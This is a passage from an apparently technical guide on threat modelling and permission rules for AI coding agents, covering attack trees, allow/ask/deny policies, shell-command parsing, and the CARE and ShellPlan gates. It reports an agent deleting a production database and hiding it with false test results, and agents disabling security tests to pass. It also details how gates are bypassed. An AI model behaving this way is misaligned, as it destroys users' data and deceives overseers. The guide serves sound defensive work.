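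An attack tree helps a team decide where to cut such a path. It has the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for it underneath. Here the goal is to run harmful code with deployment credentials, and all three of these conditions have to hold:

- The agent writes harmful code, because of injected text **or** its own mistake.
- The build server runs that code, from the build settings **or** from the tests.
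- The server has deployment credentials at the time.

The goal requires all three conditions, so blocking any one of them is enough. But if a condition can be met in more than one way, the team must block every way. Banning edits to the build settings would not block the second condition, because the agent could still edit the tests, which it has to do for its job. The first condition is no easier to block, because the team cannot reliably prevent either injection or mistakes. The third can be met in only one way, so withholding the credentials until the maintainer approves is the best option.

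Tracing every path forwards soon becomes impractical. The parser agent has four kinds of input that outsiders can influence (bug reports, packages, documentation and test output) and five tools. That gives 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 500 combinations of one input and three tool calls, and a real session may have far more calls. It is quicker to start from the few effects that would matter, such as a change to the live system, and work backwards to whatever could cause them.

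The team looked in its tool list for the combination that Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Schneider's remedy is to make sure that no session has all three. The parser agent needs private code and has to read bug reports, so the team used its network filter to block most outside communication. Another option is a rule that takes the agent's earlier actions into account, such as one that closes outside connections once the agent has read a customer's text.

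### Harm without an attacker

STRIDE and ATLAS were both built around attackers, so a team that relies on them may not look for accidents. OWASP's guide includes a threat called misaligned and deceptive behaviours, which can arise "without direct malicious input", but two of the guide's three worked examples of that threat involve an attacker.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a production database. According to OWASP, the agent made up a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos gives a slightly different cause, a maintenance task the agent had invented. Neither account mentions an attacker.

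The agent could evidently delete live data, and nobody else had to approve the deletion. OWASP attributes the incident to tools that ran without a sandbox, unvalidated prompts, and too little separation between the test and production environments. That separation was the missing independent control. If the agent's credential had worked only on a test database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. The false results also show that a team needs evidence from the database itself to detect such damage, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

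OWASP's guide classifies the incident as a supply chain attack, while Sotiropoulos uses it as the example of a rogue agent. The first label might lead a team to focus on vetting components, and the second on watching for strange behaviour. Working backwards from the loss of the production database leads more directly to the credential.

A team can find accidents of this kind by starting a path with an obstacle instead of a hostile message. At PocketOS the obstacle was a credential mismatch. For the parser agent it might be a security test that fails after a correct fix, where the easiest way to get a passing result is to switch off the test. The build server's copy of the security tests limits the harm just as it would if injected text had led the agent to switch off the test. A control near the effect usually works for both causes, so the team doesn't have to predict which one will occur.

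### Ranking by what the agent can complete

By this stage a team may have dozens of threats and time to deal with only a few. OpenAI's guide has three measures for comparing deployments, and they work for individual threats too:

- **Reachable surface** is everything the agent could get at or set in motion, including data, systems and outside addresses. For a coding agent with no sandbox, this includes every login saved on the developer's machine.
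- **Effective blast radius** is the harm that is still possible once the controls are enforced. A sandbox that hides the home folder takes those logins out of it.
- **Maximum completed effect**, which the threat model already records, is the worst outcome possible before an independent decision.

OpenAI also tells teams to consider how hard an effect is to reverse. Disclosure can be harder to reverse than it looks, because reading a file changes nothing in the system, but nobody can make an outsider forget what it contained.

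Four threats from the parser example come out in this order:

| Threat | Maximum completed effect without the controls | Reversibility | Harm still possible with the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test code reads the developer's saved logins | A thief uses the developer's cloud keys and opens other repositories | New logins stop further use, but not what the thief has already copied or deleted | The same, but only if the sandbox has a flaw |
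| 2. The build server runs the agent's code with deployment credentials | Unreviewed code runs in the live system | The team can restore the old version, but not the privacy of any data the code exposed | Wasted build time |
| 3. The agent sends private code to an outside address | Outsiders get the source code of one project | None | Code reaches the model provider |
| 4. The agent deletes uncommitted work | The developer loses some hours or days of work | None, if there is no other copy | The agent loses its own changes |

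The saved logins come first because they extend access furthest, to systems unrelated to the parser. Reversibility is only one factor in the ranking. Uncommitted work can't be recovered, but losing it ranks last because it is one person's work over a short time. The order of the middle two is less certain, and a company whose main asset is its source code might well swap them.

The team should use the second column to decide which controls to build and test first. If only one can be ready before the agent starts, it should be the sandbox that hides the home folder. The owners should use the last column to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. Ranking the threats by that column changes their order, because the build server threat is now minor, while some source code is disclosed in every session.

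The table has no column for probability because nobody has the data to fill one in for a new deployment. Many risk registers do multiply probability by impact, but a guessed probability can look more reliable than it is. In slides, for instance, Schneider recommends putting numbers on the branches of an attack tree, and suggests that a classifier might block about 85% of injections and a second guardrail about 70%, without giving a source for either figure.

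Suppose both figures are correct. If the two controls fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of attempts get past both. If the guardrail misses everything that the classifier misses, 15% do. Over 20 separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60% (1 − 0.955²⁰) in the first case and about 96% (1 − 0.85²⁰) in the second. Neither calculation accounts for a real attacker learning from each failure. Even without these numbers, the team could have concluded that it needs a limit that still holds after an injection succeeds.

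Measured frequencies are more useful than estimates. A team that has logged several hundred sessions can count how often its agent tried to contact an address outside the permitted list. Until then, it can rank threats of similar severity by facts it can check, such as who can write to the input and how many controls would have to fail. Any customer can write in a bug report, but only colleagues can change the project's instruction file, and another colleague reviews each change. If both could lead to the same harm, the team should deal with the bug report first.

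## Writing rules that allow, ask or deny

To turn a threat into a rule, a team works out which action would cause the harm, what that action would affect, and whether the task ever requires it. One entry in the parser agent's threat model is that the agent switches off a security test so that its change passes. The agent would do this with the tool that edits files, the damage would be to the security tests, and the threat model excludes changes to them. The decision is therefore deny:

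```
who:        parser-agent
tool:       edit file
arguments:  path is inside tests/security
state:      any
decision:   deny
reason:     Changes to security tests need a separate request
```

The rule covers only part of the threat, because code that the agent runs during the tests could also write to those files, so the team still relies on the build server's copy of the security tests. But the rule stops ordinary attempts earlier, and the refusal includes the reason, so the agent may go back to fixing the parser. Some threats can't be turned into rules. For example, a tool call doesn't show whether the maintainer will later approve a harmful change.

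### The parts of a rule

Most harnesses build rules from similar parts but name them differently. According to Google's *Policy engine* documentation, a rule in the Gemini CLI coding agent can specify a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts), a tool, a pattern for the arguments, a mode, a decision and a message to show on refusal. A rule with fewer conditions covers more actions, so without its path, the rule above would stop the agent from editing anything.

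Rules need conditions on a tool's arguments because many tools have both harmless and harmful uses. In an example from *MetaPermit* (2026), a user asks a banking agent to return a friend's overpayment for dinner. A ban on sending money would make the task impossible, so the policy has to distinguish this refund from a payment to someone else. Rules can also have conditions on the state of the session, such as whether the sandbox is on or whether the agent has already opened a draft.

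Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe an open-source harness and define its gate as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

The gate takes a tool from the set T, the proposed call's arguments from the set of possible arguments A, the current session state Σ and the policy in force P. It returns allow, ask (written PROMPT) or deny.

A rule r = ⟨qₙ, qₐ, qₛ, o⟩ consists of three tests and an outcome. The tests apply to the tool's name, its arguments and the state, and the rule matches only if all three succeed. No separate test covers who is acting, so a harness with several agents would have to record the agent's identity as part of the state.

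The gate's decisions are only as reliable as these inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent may send a customer a reply if the call includes a confidence score of at least 0.9. The model supplies that score itself, so a manipulated model could report 0.95. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids this problem in a system that converts written policies into rules. The system's gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer. In a simulated airline service, the share of data-changing calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% with this gate.

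### Permitted lists, forbidden lists and default deny

A team can list the actions an agent may take and refuse the rest, or list the actions it may not take (a denylist) and allow the rest. A denylist is quicker to write and rarely obstructs the agent's work, which suits open-ended tasks in a disposable environment. But to prevent a harm, the team has to think of every way the agent could cause it. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists from real projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block what they were meant to block, and that completing one would take about 217 more commands on average.

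A permitted list needs only the actions that the task requires. The team will probably leave some out, since it can't predict every step the agent will choose, which will cause false blocks. But a false block is easy to notice because the work stops, whereas a false allow may go unnoticed until something is missing. A permitted list also handles new tools better. If an update adds a tool for deleting branches, the agent can't use it until someone adds it to the list.

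The two kinds of list also behave differently when the gate lacks information. If the gate cannot determine which branch a push would change, a rule that forbids pushes to the main branch does not match, so the gate allows the push. A rule that permits pushes only to the agent's own branch does not match either, but in that case the gate refuses the push. For policies about confirmation or authorisation, Yu and colleagues therefore prefer rules that require a condition to be true.

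A gate set to default deny refuses any action that no rule mentions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI systems in companies, uses this setting. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows any action in which its policies find no suspicious flow of information.

A gate's real default can be hard to see. In OpenCode's *Permissions*, the documentation for an open-source coding agent, every agent starts with a rule that allows all actions, so the gate never reaches its fallback, which is to ask when no rule matches. Agentao refuses calls to unknown tools, but if no rule matches a known tool, the gate allows the call unless the tool is flagged as requiring confirmation. A dangerous tool would therefore run if someone forgot to flag it. Jin and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unclear how often that would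 happen.

Asking by default can be a sensible compromise while a developer is present and the team is still learning what the agent needs. For an agent that runs unattended, denying by default is better because nobody is there to answer.

A forbidden list is still useful as a second layer under default deny. The parser agent has no permission to merge, so a rule against merging has no effect at first. But permitted lists tend to grow, and a colleague might later allow every action on the code host to save time. If denials take precedence, the old rule still blocks merges.

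### When rules conflict

When an action matches several rules, the gate needs a way to choose between them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. As Anthropic explains, a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the same effect in Codex, which applies the strictest decision among all matching rules. The main alternative is written order, in which the gate reads the policy from top to bottom and applies the first matching rule.

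Suppose the parser team writes these two rules:

1. Allow a push to the agent's own branch.
2. Deny a push to any branch.

The agent finishes its fix and pushes it to its own branch, so both rules match. If the gate checks the rules in the order they are written, it stops at the allow rule and the push succeeds. A push to any other branch would reach the deny rule and fail, as the team intended. If the gate checks deny rules first, it refuses every push, and the agent cannot deliver its work. The team then has to write the exception into the deny rule: "deny a push to any branch except the agent's own".

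Checking rules in the order they are written makes exceptions easier to express, because whoever writes a rule can assume that the earlier ones did not match. The policy in *MetaPermit* uses this to check that a request is comprehensible before comparing the details of a payment with it. But each new rule must also go in the right place. If a colleague adds "allow any action on the code host" at the top, it overrides every denial below it, including the ban on merging. If denials are checked first, the ban holds wherever the new rule appears. Checking denials first is better for a policy that several people edit, because the typical error is then a blocked push that somebody reports the same day.

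Other products check rules in different orders, so a policy can change meaning when a team copies it from one product to another. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so it would refuse every push under the two rules above. An agent tool from Docker checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an ask rule has no effect on an action that an allow rule also matches.

Rules can also conflict between layers, such as company, project and user policies. It is safest if a lower layer can only narrow what a higher one permits. The gate gets a decision from each layer and applies the strictest. If the company's policy is to ask before the agent installs a package, the project can change that to deny but not to allow. This is particularly important for coding agents because the project's settings are often stored in the repository. If those settings could widen the policy,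 anyone able to edit them could give the agent permissions that the company withheld.

Existing products only partly work this way. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, no level of settings can lift a denial made at another level. *Command Policy*, from the cloud management software company DuploCloud, gives denials the same force but combines the allow rules from every layer, so a project can approve commands that the company's policy does not mention. In Gemini CLI, an administrator's rule overrides a user's whether the user's rule is stricter or looser, so users may be unable to set stricter limits than the administrator's. Before relying on layers, a team should test whether a project can add permissions and put its most important denials in the highest layer.

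### A default for each kind of effect

Many tools would need similar rules, so a team can save work by grouping actions by their effects and choosing a default for each group instead of writing a separate rule for every tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that labelling tools this way takes little effort, since each needs hardly more than one label, a flag and a note of what it reads and changes.

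| Effect | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open a source file | Allow inside the workspace |
| Reversible change inside the workspace | Edit the parser | Allow |
| Irreversible change | Delete a storage volume | Ask |
| Outside communication | Send a request to a new address | Deny, except for listed destinations |
| Change of permissions or policy | Turn off required reviews | Deny |

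An agent reads constantly, and reading changes nothing, so asking for approval of each file would interrupt the user often and add little protection. The policy should allow reads only inside the workspace, because anything the agent has read could later leak. It should also allow reversible changes there if the agent works in a separate copy. Gemini CLI normally asks before an edit, which makes more sense if the agent works directly on the developer's only copy.

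Asking suits irreversible changes because they are sometimes part of the job. Someone may want an old storage volume deleted, and a person can check which volume it is. *Small agents should know what their tools do* similarly requires the user to confirm a proposal before the agent makes a destructive call. If the task never needs such a change, the team can deny it.

Outside communication is harder to judge. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from effects that others can see, which may be irreversible. A person reviewing each message might not recognise private code inside a long or encoded request. Destinations are easier to check than content, so the default rule should deny outside communication except to named destinations. Asking works better for messages the reviewer can read in full, such as a short email to a customer.

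Rules should deny an agent's changes to permissions or to the gating policy, even if someone is available to approve them. Once an agent has turned off required reviews, for example, it can merge unreviewed code without breaking any rule. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades agent actions in twelve classes, describes changes to permissions and branch protection as irreversible and "risk-amplifying". If the project needs such a change, a person can make it outside the agent's session.

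Some tools could belong to several groups. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) recommends classifying a tool by its broadest effect and lowering the class only for a narrow form that the rule describes exactly. The absence of a dangerous word is not enough to lower the class. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT looks like a read but may call a function that changes data.

Controls elsewhere can also affect whether an action is classed as reversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts opening a pull request as reversible and merging as only semi-reversible. But for the parser agent, opening a draft pull request is reversible only because the build server withholds its deployment credentials until the maintainer approves.

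### The rules for the parser agent

The table below applies to `parser-agent`. The gate checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and refuses anything that matches none of them. For an allow rule, the last column gives the threat that explains its limits.

| No. | Tool | Arguments | State | Decision | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit file | Security tests or build settings | Any | Deny | The agent switches off a security test, or the build server runs altered settings with its own credentials |
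| 2 | Edit file | Instruction file, permission settings or MCP settings | Any | Deny | Injected text affects later sessions |
| 3 | Read file | Outside the working copy | Any | Deny | The agent reads the developer's saved logins |
| 4 | Merge or deploy | Any | Any | Deny | Unreviewed code reaches the main branch or the live system |
| 5 | Change repository settings | Any | Any | Deny | The agent gives itself the right to merge |
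| 6 | Push | Any branch except the agent's own | Any | Deny | The agent puts its change straight into the main branch |
| 7 | Install a package, or edit the project's package list | Any package new to the project | Any | Ask | A hostile package runs its code |
| 8 | Read file | Inside the working copy | Any | Allow | Saved logins leak from elsewhere on the machine |
| 9 | Edit file | Inside the working copy | The copy is separate from the developer's | Allow | The developer loses uncommitted work |
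| 10 | Run tests | The project's test command, with any of its test files | The sandbox is on | Allow | Test code steals logins or sends code out |
| 11 | Fetch documentation | The internal copy only | Any | Allow | Private code leaves in a web request |
| 12 | Push | The agent's own branch | Fewer than ten pushes in the past hour | Allow | Repeated pushes overload the build server |
| 13 | Open pull request | A draft in this repository | No draft yet for this task | Allow | Private code ends up in an outsider's repository, or drafts pile up |

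The first two rules are exceptions to the general permission to edit the working copy. The other four denials repeat what default deny already does, in case someone later adds a permission that is too broad.

The package rule covers two actions because the agent could either install a package itself or add it to the package list for the build server to install. Editing the list also matches the permission to change files in the working copy, but the gate checks ask before allow, so the developer gets a prompt. In Docker's order, the edit would go through without a prompt unless the team excluded the package list from the general permission. If the agent runs overnight, the rule should deny both actions instead of waiting for an answer. Gemini CLI does this automatically by treating ask as deny when nobody is present.

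The permission to edit is broader than the task, which mentions only the parser and its tests, because the cause of the crash might be in a shared function elsewhere. The maintainer will see every changed line in the draft. The permission to run tests is also broad and is acceptable only with the sandbox on, so the rule requires it.

Recording the threat beside each rule helps when someone wants to change the policy. If the developer complains about the limit of ten pushes an hour, the maintainer can see that it protects the build server and raise it if the server has spare capacity. If nobody can name a threat for a rule, the team should remove the rule or add the missing threat to the threat model. Some threats will have no rule in the table. For instance, the team filters bug reports before the agent reads them to keep customers' details out of the draft.

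Most of these actions will reach the gate as shell commands, so the gate has to interpret each command to determine which rules apply.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose the parser project is written in Python and the developer, tired of approving test runs, adds a rule that allows any Python command. The agent can then write a Python program to do almost anything the developer's account can do, including actions that other rules forbid. The policy looks as detailed as before, but only the sandbox and the controls on other systems still limit the agent.

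This mistake is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python, which are almost as permissive. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) found far fewer such rules in public repositories. Of 2,660 agent setups, 2.5% had settings that granted overly broad permission to run commands. Among setups with settings files or hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session), the share was 12.6%. Many people probably keep such rules in unpublished personal settings. Kapner and colleagues counted the permissions declared in files, not what agents did with them.

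In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and Claude Code ignores allow rules that it recognises as this broad. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete, as lists of forbidden items usually are. A more reliable remedy is to allow a specific task instead of a whole program. The parser agent's rule names the project's test command, so the agent can run tests without an approval prompt but can't start an arbitrary Python program directly.

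A rule can also be too narrow. If the team permitted only the full test suite, the gate would stop the agent each time it tried to run the one test that reproduces the crash. After enough interruptions, the developer might well switch the gate off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some of these users have good reasons, such as working in a disposable virtual machine, so the figure doesn't show how many gave up because of badly written rules. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools.

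Strict rules can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks even if they stop attacks. Yu and colleagues tested one version of their policy on an agent in a simulated office chat. They replaced a rule that never took effect with one that refused any recipient the user had not named. The new rule cut the number of harmful actions that got through in 105 attack tests from 15 to none. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because it often had to find the right recipient by reading.

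Other rules block work without protecting anything, usually because someone has translated a requirement badly. In the same research, a language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating the user. Another draft rule required confirmation for eight tools that only looked up information or did calculations. A third was meant to allow payment requests only for overdue bills, but it blocked requests for those bills instead. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in sessions where the agent had done its job correctly.

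For the parser agent, the fix is to allow the test command with any of the project's test files. The agent can then run one test or all of them without asking for approval, and the sandbox limits any damage.

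## How a gate reads a shell command

The parser agent's rules refer to actions such as pushing a branch or reading a file, but many coding agents do all of these through one shell tool. The gate then receives a line of text and must identify the actions in it. A typed tool call is easier to judge because the tool's name and each argument arrive in separate fields. A shell command is a small program that can contain several actions. The shell rewrites parts of the command before running it, and the programs the command starts can run other code.

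### Several actions in one line

Agents often combine several commands in one shell call. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), agents had only a shell for tasks at a simulated software company. The median call contained four commands, and 94.3% of calls were more complex than a single plain command.

Suppose the parser agent writes a line that runs the tests and then pushes to the main branch. If the gate only compares the start of the line with its rules, it finds the permitted test command and lets the push through too. The gate can prevent this by parsing the line, or splitting it into parts according to the shell's grammar, and applying the rules to every part. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs a combined command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and its deny rules apply if any part matches, including a command nested inside another.

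Codex splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. OpenAI explains that if the line contains anything else, such as a variable or a redirection (which sends output to a file), Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single item. This prevents a rule that allows the test command from accidentally approving the rest of the script. But a rule that forbids a command inside the script may not match either, so the outcome depends on what the gate does when no rule matches. The parser team's policy refuses such a script, and the agent can try again with simpler commands.

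### Text that changes before it runs

Bash, a widely used shell, rewrites commands in a series of steps called expansions. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, a page of the Bash manual, gives their order. Bash first expands lists in braces, then replaces the shortcut for the home folder, variables, sums and embedded commands with their values. Next, it splits the results into words, replaces filename patterns with the names of matching files, and removes the quotation marks. A gate normally checks the text before any of this happens. For example, `rm *.tmp` deletes whichever files match when Bash expands the pattern, and the text doesn't show which files those will be.

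A gate can work out some of these values without running anything. If it can't work out a value, it should refuse the command or ask for approval. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that labels some constructs, such as embedded commands, "undecidable" instead of guessing what they will do. That gate also refuses an action if its own software fails during the check.

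The gate also has to resolve file paths, which means finding the file each path really leads to. A path inside the working copy could lead to the developer's saved logins through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. In Claude Code, an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the real file match it, while a deny rule applies if either one does. Because a link could change after the check, Claude Code's file tools confirm the location again when they open the file.

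Rules that match the text of a command have a related weakness, because the same request can be written in many ways. Anthropic describes patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments as fragile, and warns that a deny rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Better parsing would solve only part of the problem, because lists of forbidden commands also have gaps. Chen and Lin found that these gaps arise because the people who write the lists overlook lesser-known commands and deliberately leave out versatile ones that have legitimate uses.

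### Programs that run other code

Parsing identifies the programs in a line, but not the code they will run. This is a problem with test commands, build tools, package installers and language interpreters. It is also a problem with some programs for viewing or searching files, because certain options let them write files or start other programs. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested 55 harmful uses of supposedly read-only programs against the command checks of eight coding agents. The strictest check allowed 9 of them, and the most permissive allowed 47.

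For viewing and searching programs, the gate should list the options each program may receive and refuse all others. Such a list would not work for build and test tools because their purpose is to run code. A team should run them only in a sandbox, as the parser agent's rule for tests requires. *Flowsh* (2026) argues that even simple commands can have unpredictable effects, and proposes monitoring them as they run.

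### Two interpretations of one command

In all eight agents that Li tested, the gate interprets a command with its own parser and then passes the original text to a shell, which interprets it again. If the two interpretations differ, the shell may do something the gate did not approve. Li found 17 separate causes of harmful approvals, of which 15 were defects and two were permissive default settings. Some involved differences in where the gate and the shell separated one command from the next, and others involved program options that the gate did not examine.

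Approving a command can also weaken its sandboxing. According to OpenAI's documentation, an allow rule in Codex lets a command run outside the sandbox. Li found that this happened even when the developer had selected a read-only sandbox. A team that uses Codex should therefore write allow rules only for commands it would accept without a sandbox. More generally, Li recommends that approving a command never change how tightly the system confines it.

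These flaws are common. Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass shell approval from July 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 113 were about OpenClaw, the agent that cleared Summer Yue's inbox.

Li built a gate called ShellPlan to remove the second interpretation. It parses a command once into a plan, checks the plan, and then starts the approved programs without a shell. Under read-only policies, it admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. In a test with ten models, none of 90 attack runs succeeded, compared with 62 of 90 without a gate.

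ShellPlan understands only part of the shell's language, so it also refuses harmless commands. The ten models completed 74 of 100 ordinary task runs with it and 93 without it. The four smaller models fell from 33 to 18 of 40, while the six stronger ones fell only from 60 to 56 of 60 because they usually found another way to write the command. The test was deliberately hard, since 40 of the 100 runs asked for features that ShellPlan does not support. But ShellPlan also refused many harmless commands in recorded sessions from real coding agents. It admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another, where every command began by changing to the project's folder. A team would need to check how its own agent writes commands before adopting such a gate.

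### How CARE scores a command

Parsing identifies the commands in a line, but the policy still needs a rule for each of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a different approach with a verifier that estimates how dangerous any shell command is. It works in six steps:

1. Canonicalisation. CARE removes wrappers that only start another command, and undoes quoting and simple encodings. It runs nothing while doing this, and keeps the original text alongside the cleaned version.
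2. Parsing. An open-source parser turns the command into a tree of programs, arguments, operators and redirections. CARE scores the structure from 0 to 1 by its riskiest feature. Passing one command's output to another scores 0.05, but passing it to a program that will run it as code scores 1. If the parser fails and the text contains high-risk words, CARE denies the command.
3. Semantic class. CARE looks up the command's name in a list of about 250 and assigns it to one of nine classes. The base score is 0 for reading, 0.15 for writing ordinary files, 0.75 for changing permissions and 1 for destruction. Risky options raise it.
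4. Path check. CARE resolves each path and scores it by how sensitive the location is and whether the command reads or writes there. In system folders such as `/etc`, most reads score 0.10 and writes 0.70. Saved credentials score at least 0.85 either way. If there are several paths, the highest score counts.
5. Pattern rules. CARE compares the command with 139 patterns of known misuse, 92 of them from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A match scores the rule's confidence multiplied by a weight for its source, which is 1 for ATT&CK and 0.60 for rules the researchers wrote themselves. Again the highest score counts.
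6. Weighted score. CARE combines the four results:

```
score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. If the score is in between, CARE denies the command if it finds even one strong piece of evidence, such as a write to a protected location or any access to saved credentials. A language model judges the remaining commands. It receives each command with the evidence and is instructed to answer "dangerous" when unsure.

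Three commands show how the scores work:

| | Read `/etc/os-release` | Add a line to `/etc/profile` | Copy a build to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Path | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Structure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted score | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.345 |
| Result | Allow | Deny | The model decides: allow |

The first file only records which version of the operating system is installed. The second contains commands that run whenever someone logs in, so an attacker who can add a line may be able to run code again later. Both files are in `/etc`, so a rule that blocked every mention of that folder would also stop the harmless read. The totals for the read and the write assume that no pattern rule matches. A match would only raise the write's total further above the upper threshold. The copy, one of the researchers' own worked cases, matches a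 pattern for transfers between machines, which could be a routine deployment or data theft.

The weights limit the semantic, path and pattern checks to 0.30 each, so none of them can reach the upper threshold alone. If the parser agent tried to read the developer's cloud keys, the path check would contribute only 0.255, but CARE would still deny the command because the file contains credentials. A program missing from the list of names gets a semantic score of 0.35, which contributes 0.105. CARE therefore allows an unfamiliar program if nothing else about the command looks risky. A team that wants default deny has to put an allowlist in front of CARE.

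CARE doesn't receive the developer's request or the conversation, so it can't determine whether an action belongs to the task. Merging a pull request isn't dangerous in general, and CARE has no class for it, so the parser team would still need its own rule against merging.

### What the tests of CARE found

Liu and colleagues compared CARE with other guards on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from two public collections of attack tests, and most of the safe ones from a public set of everyday shell commands. The researchers tuned CARE on a separate set and kept close variants of a command out of the test.

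They also measured how many of 300 ordinary tasks an agent could complete within five turns with each guard. In a third test, they asked a model to carry out harmful tasks and collected 600 commands it wrote. They then used a sandbox to run the commands that each guard allowed. The last column of the table gives the share of the 600 that passed the guard and ran successfully.

| Guard | Dangerous commands detected | False blocks | Mean time per command | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack commands that ran |
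|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 ms | 65.33% | 74.83% |
| List of 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms | 63.67% | 72.67% |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a set of fixed rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms | 65.33% | 55.50% |
| Language model that judges every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms | 57.67% | 51.33% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms | 49.33% | 26.33% |
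| CARE without its model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms | 64.33% | 37.33% |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms | 65.33% | 52.50% |

The list of text patterns blocked no safe commands but missed more than four in five dangerous ones. Granite Guardian detected the most dangerous commands, but it also blocked nearly half of the safe ones, so agents completed fewer tasks. CARE detected three-quarters of the dangerous commands and blocked only three safe ones. Agents completed as many tasks with CARE as with no guard. With one attempt at each task, they completed 57.00% with CARE, 57.33% without a guard and 50.00% with the model that judged every command.

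The researchers removed parts of CARE one at a time from the version without the model. Detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the semantic class, 52.73% without the path check, 60.91% without the pattern rules and 73.18% without the structural score. The pattern rules also contributed to five of that version's six false blocks. A command's meaning and the location it affects were therefore much more informative than its structure, although the other checks still rely on the parser to separate programs from their arguments.

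In the main test, 117 commands had scores between the thresholds. CARE settled 94 of them on strong evidence and sent only 23 to the language model. The model allowed three, all harmless copies between servers. Three commands are too few to show that the model reliably reduces false blocks.

In the sandbox test, the model raised the share of attack commands that ran under CARE from 37.33% to 52.50%, because it approved some that the fixed checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the same model had written the attack commands. A team whose agent reads text from strangers would be safer refusing the uncertain commands, though this would block a few more harmless ones. The percentages are useful for comparing guards, but they don't measure damage, since a command counted as harmful if it passed the guard and ran without an error.

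Even in the main test, 53 of the 220 dangerous commands passed. By the researchers' rough grouping, 30 of the 53 were attempts to reach outside the workspace, which a sandbox around the parser agent could largely contain. When the researchers made CARE stricter by reducing the lower threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without the model, detection rose to 96.82%, but false blocks rose to 23.10%. An unfamiliar program contributes 0.105, which is between those two values and probably explains much of the change.

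CARE evaluates each command separately, so if an agent downloaded a file with one command, made it executable with another and ran it with a third, CARE would not connect them. A rule that takes earlier actions into account could connect the three commands.

Some of the comparisons may also favour CARE. OpenClaw4Layer was the researchers' own re-implementation of a published design, and another guard in the study was an approximation, so the originals might do better. Granite Guardian was built to judge general text, not shell commands. Many of CARE's pattern rules come from the ATT&CK catalogue, and 137 of the dangerous test commands came from a collection organised by that catalogue. The false-block rate also depends on the commands tested. CARE blocked between 8.13% and 13.04% of the safe commands in three further tests, which deliberately included some that look dangerous, such as routine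 deletions of temporary files. The figures for a team's own agent are likely to differ, especially since dangerous commands are much rarer in real work than in these tests.

### Typed operations instead of a shell

A team can avoid most of these problems by replacing the shell with a few typed operations. For the parser agent, these might be reading a file, editing a file, running a named test, requesting a package, fetching a page of documentation, pushing its work and opening a draft pull request. The gate would no longer need to find a push inside a line of text. The push operation could also omit the branch field, so the agent couldn't specify the main branch.

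For web access, Anthropic similarly recommends blocking the shell's download programs and giving the agent a separate fetch tool with a list of permitted sites, instead of writing a pattern for the addresses a shell command may contact. The sandbox still needs to limit the shell's network access, because other programs can also make connections.

Jing's gate can accept structured requests that state the operation, the full file paths and the arguments, in which case it never parses shell text. It can also translate sufficiently simple shell commands into the same form. Jing ran 65 test payloads on Linux, and 25 had effects outside the permitted area without the gate, compared with none when the gate was used. The gate blocked no harmless payloads. The test was small and designed by Jing. The gate also cannot detect effects outside the file system.

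A gate can still misjudge typed requests. During development, two parts of Jing's system interpreted the same field differently, so the gate made opposite decisions about the same request depending on how it arrived. A typed operation can also have broad effects, so the parser agent's test operation would still need the sandbox.

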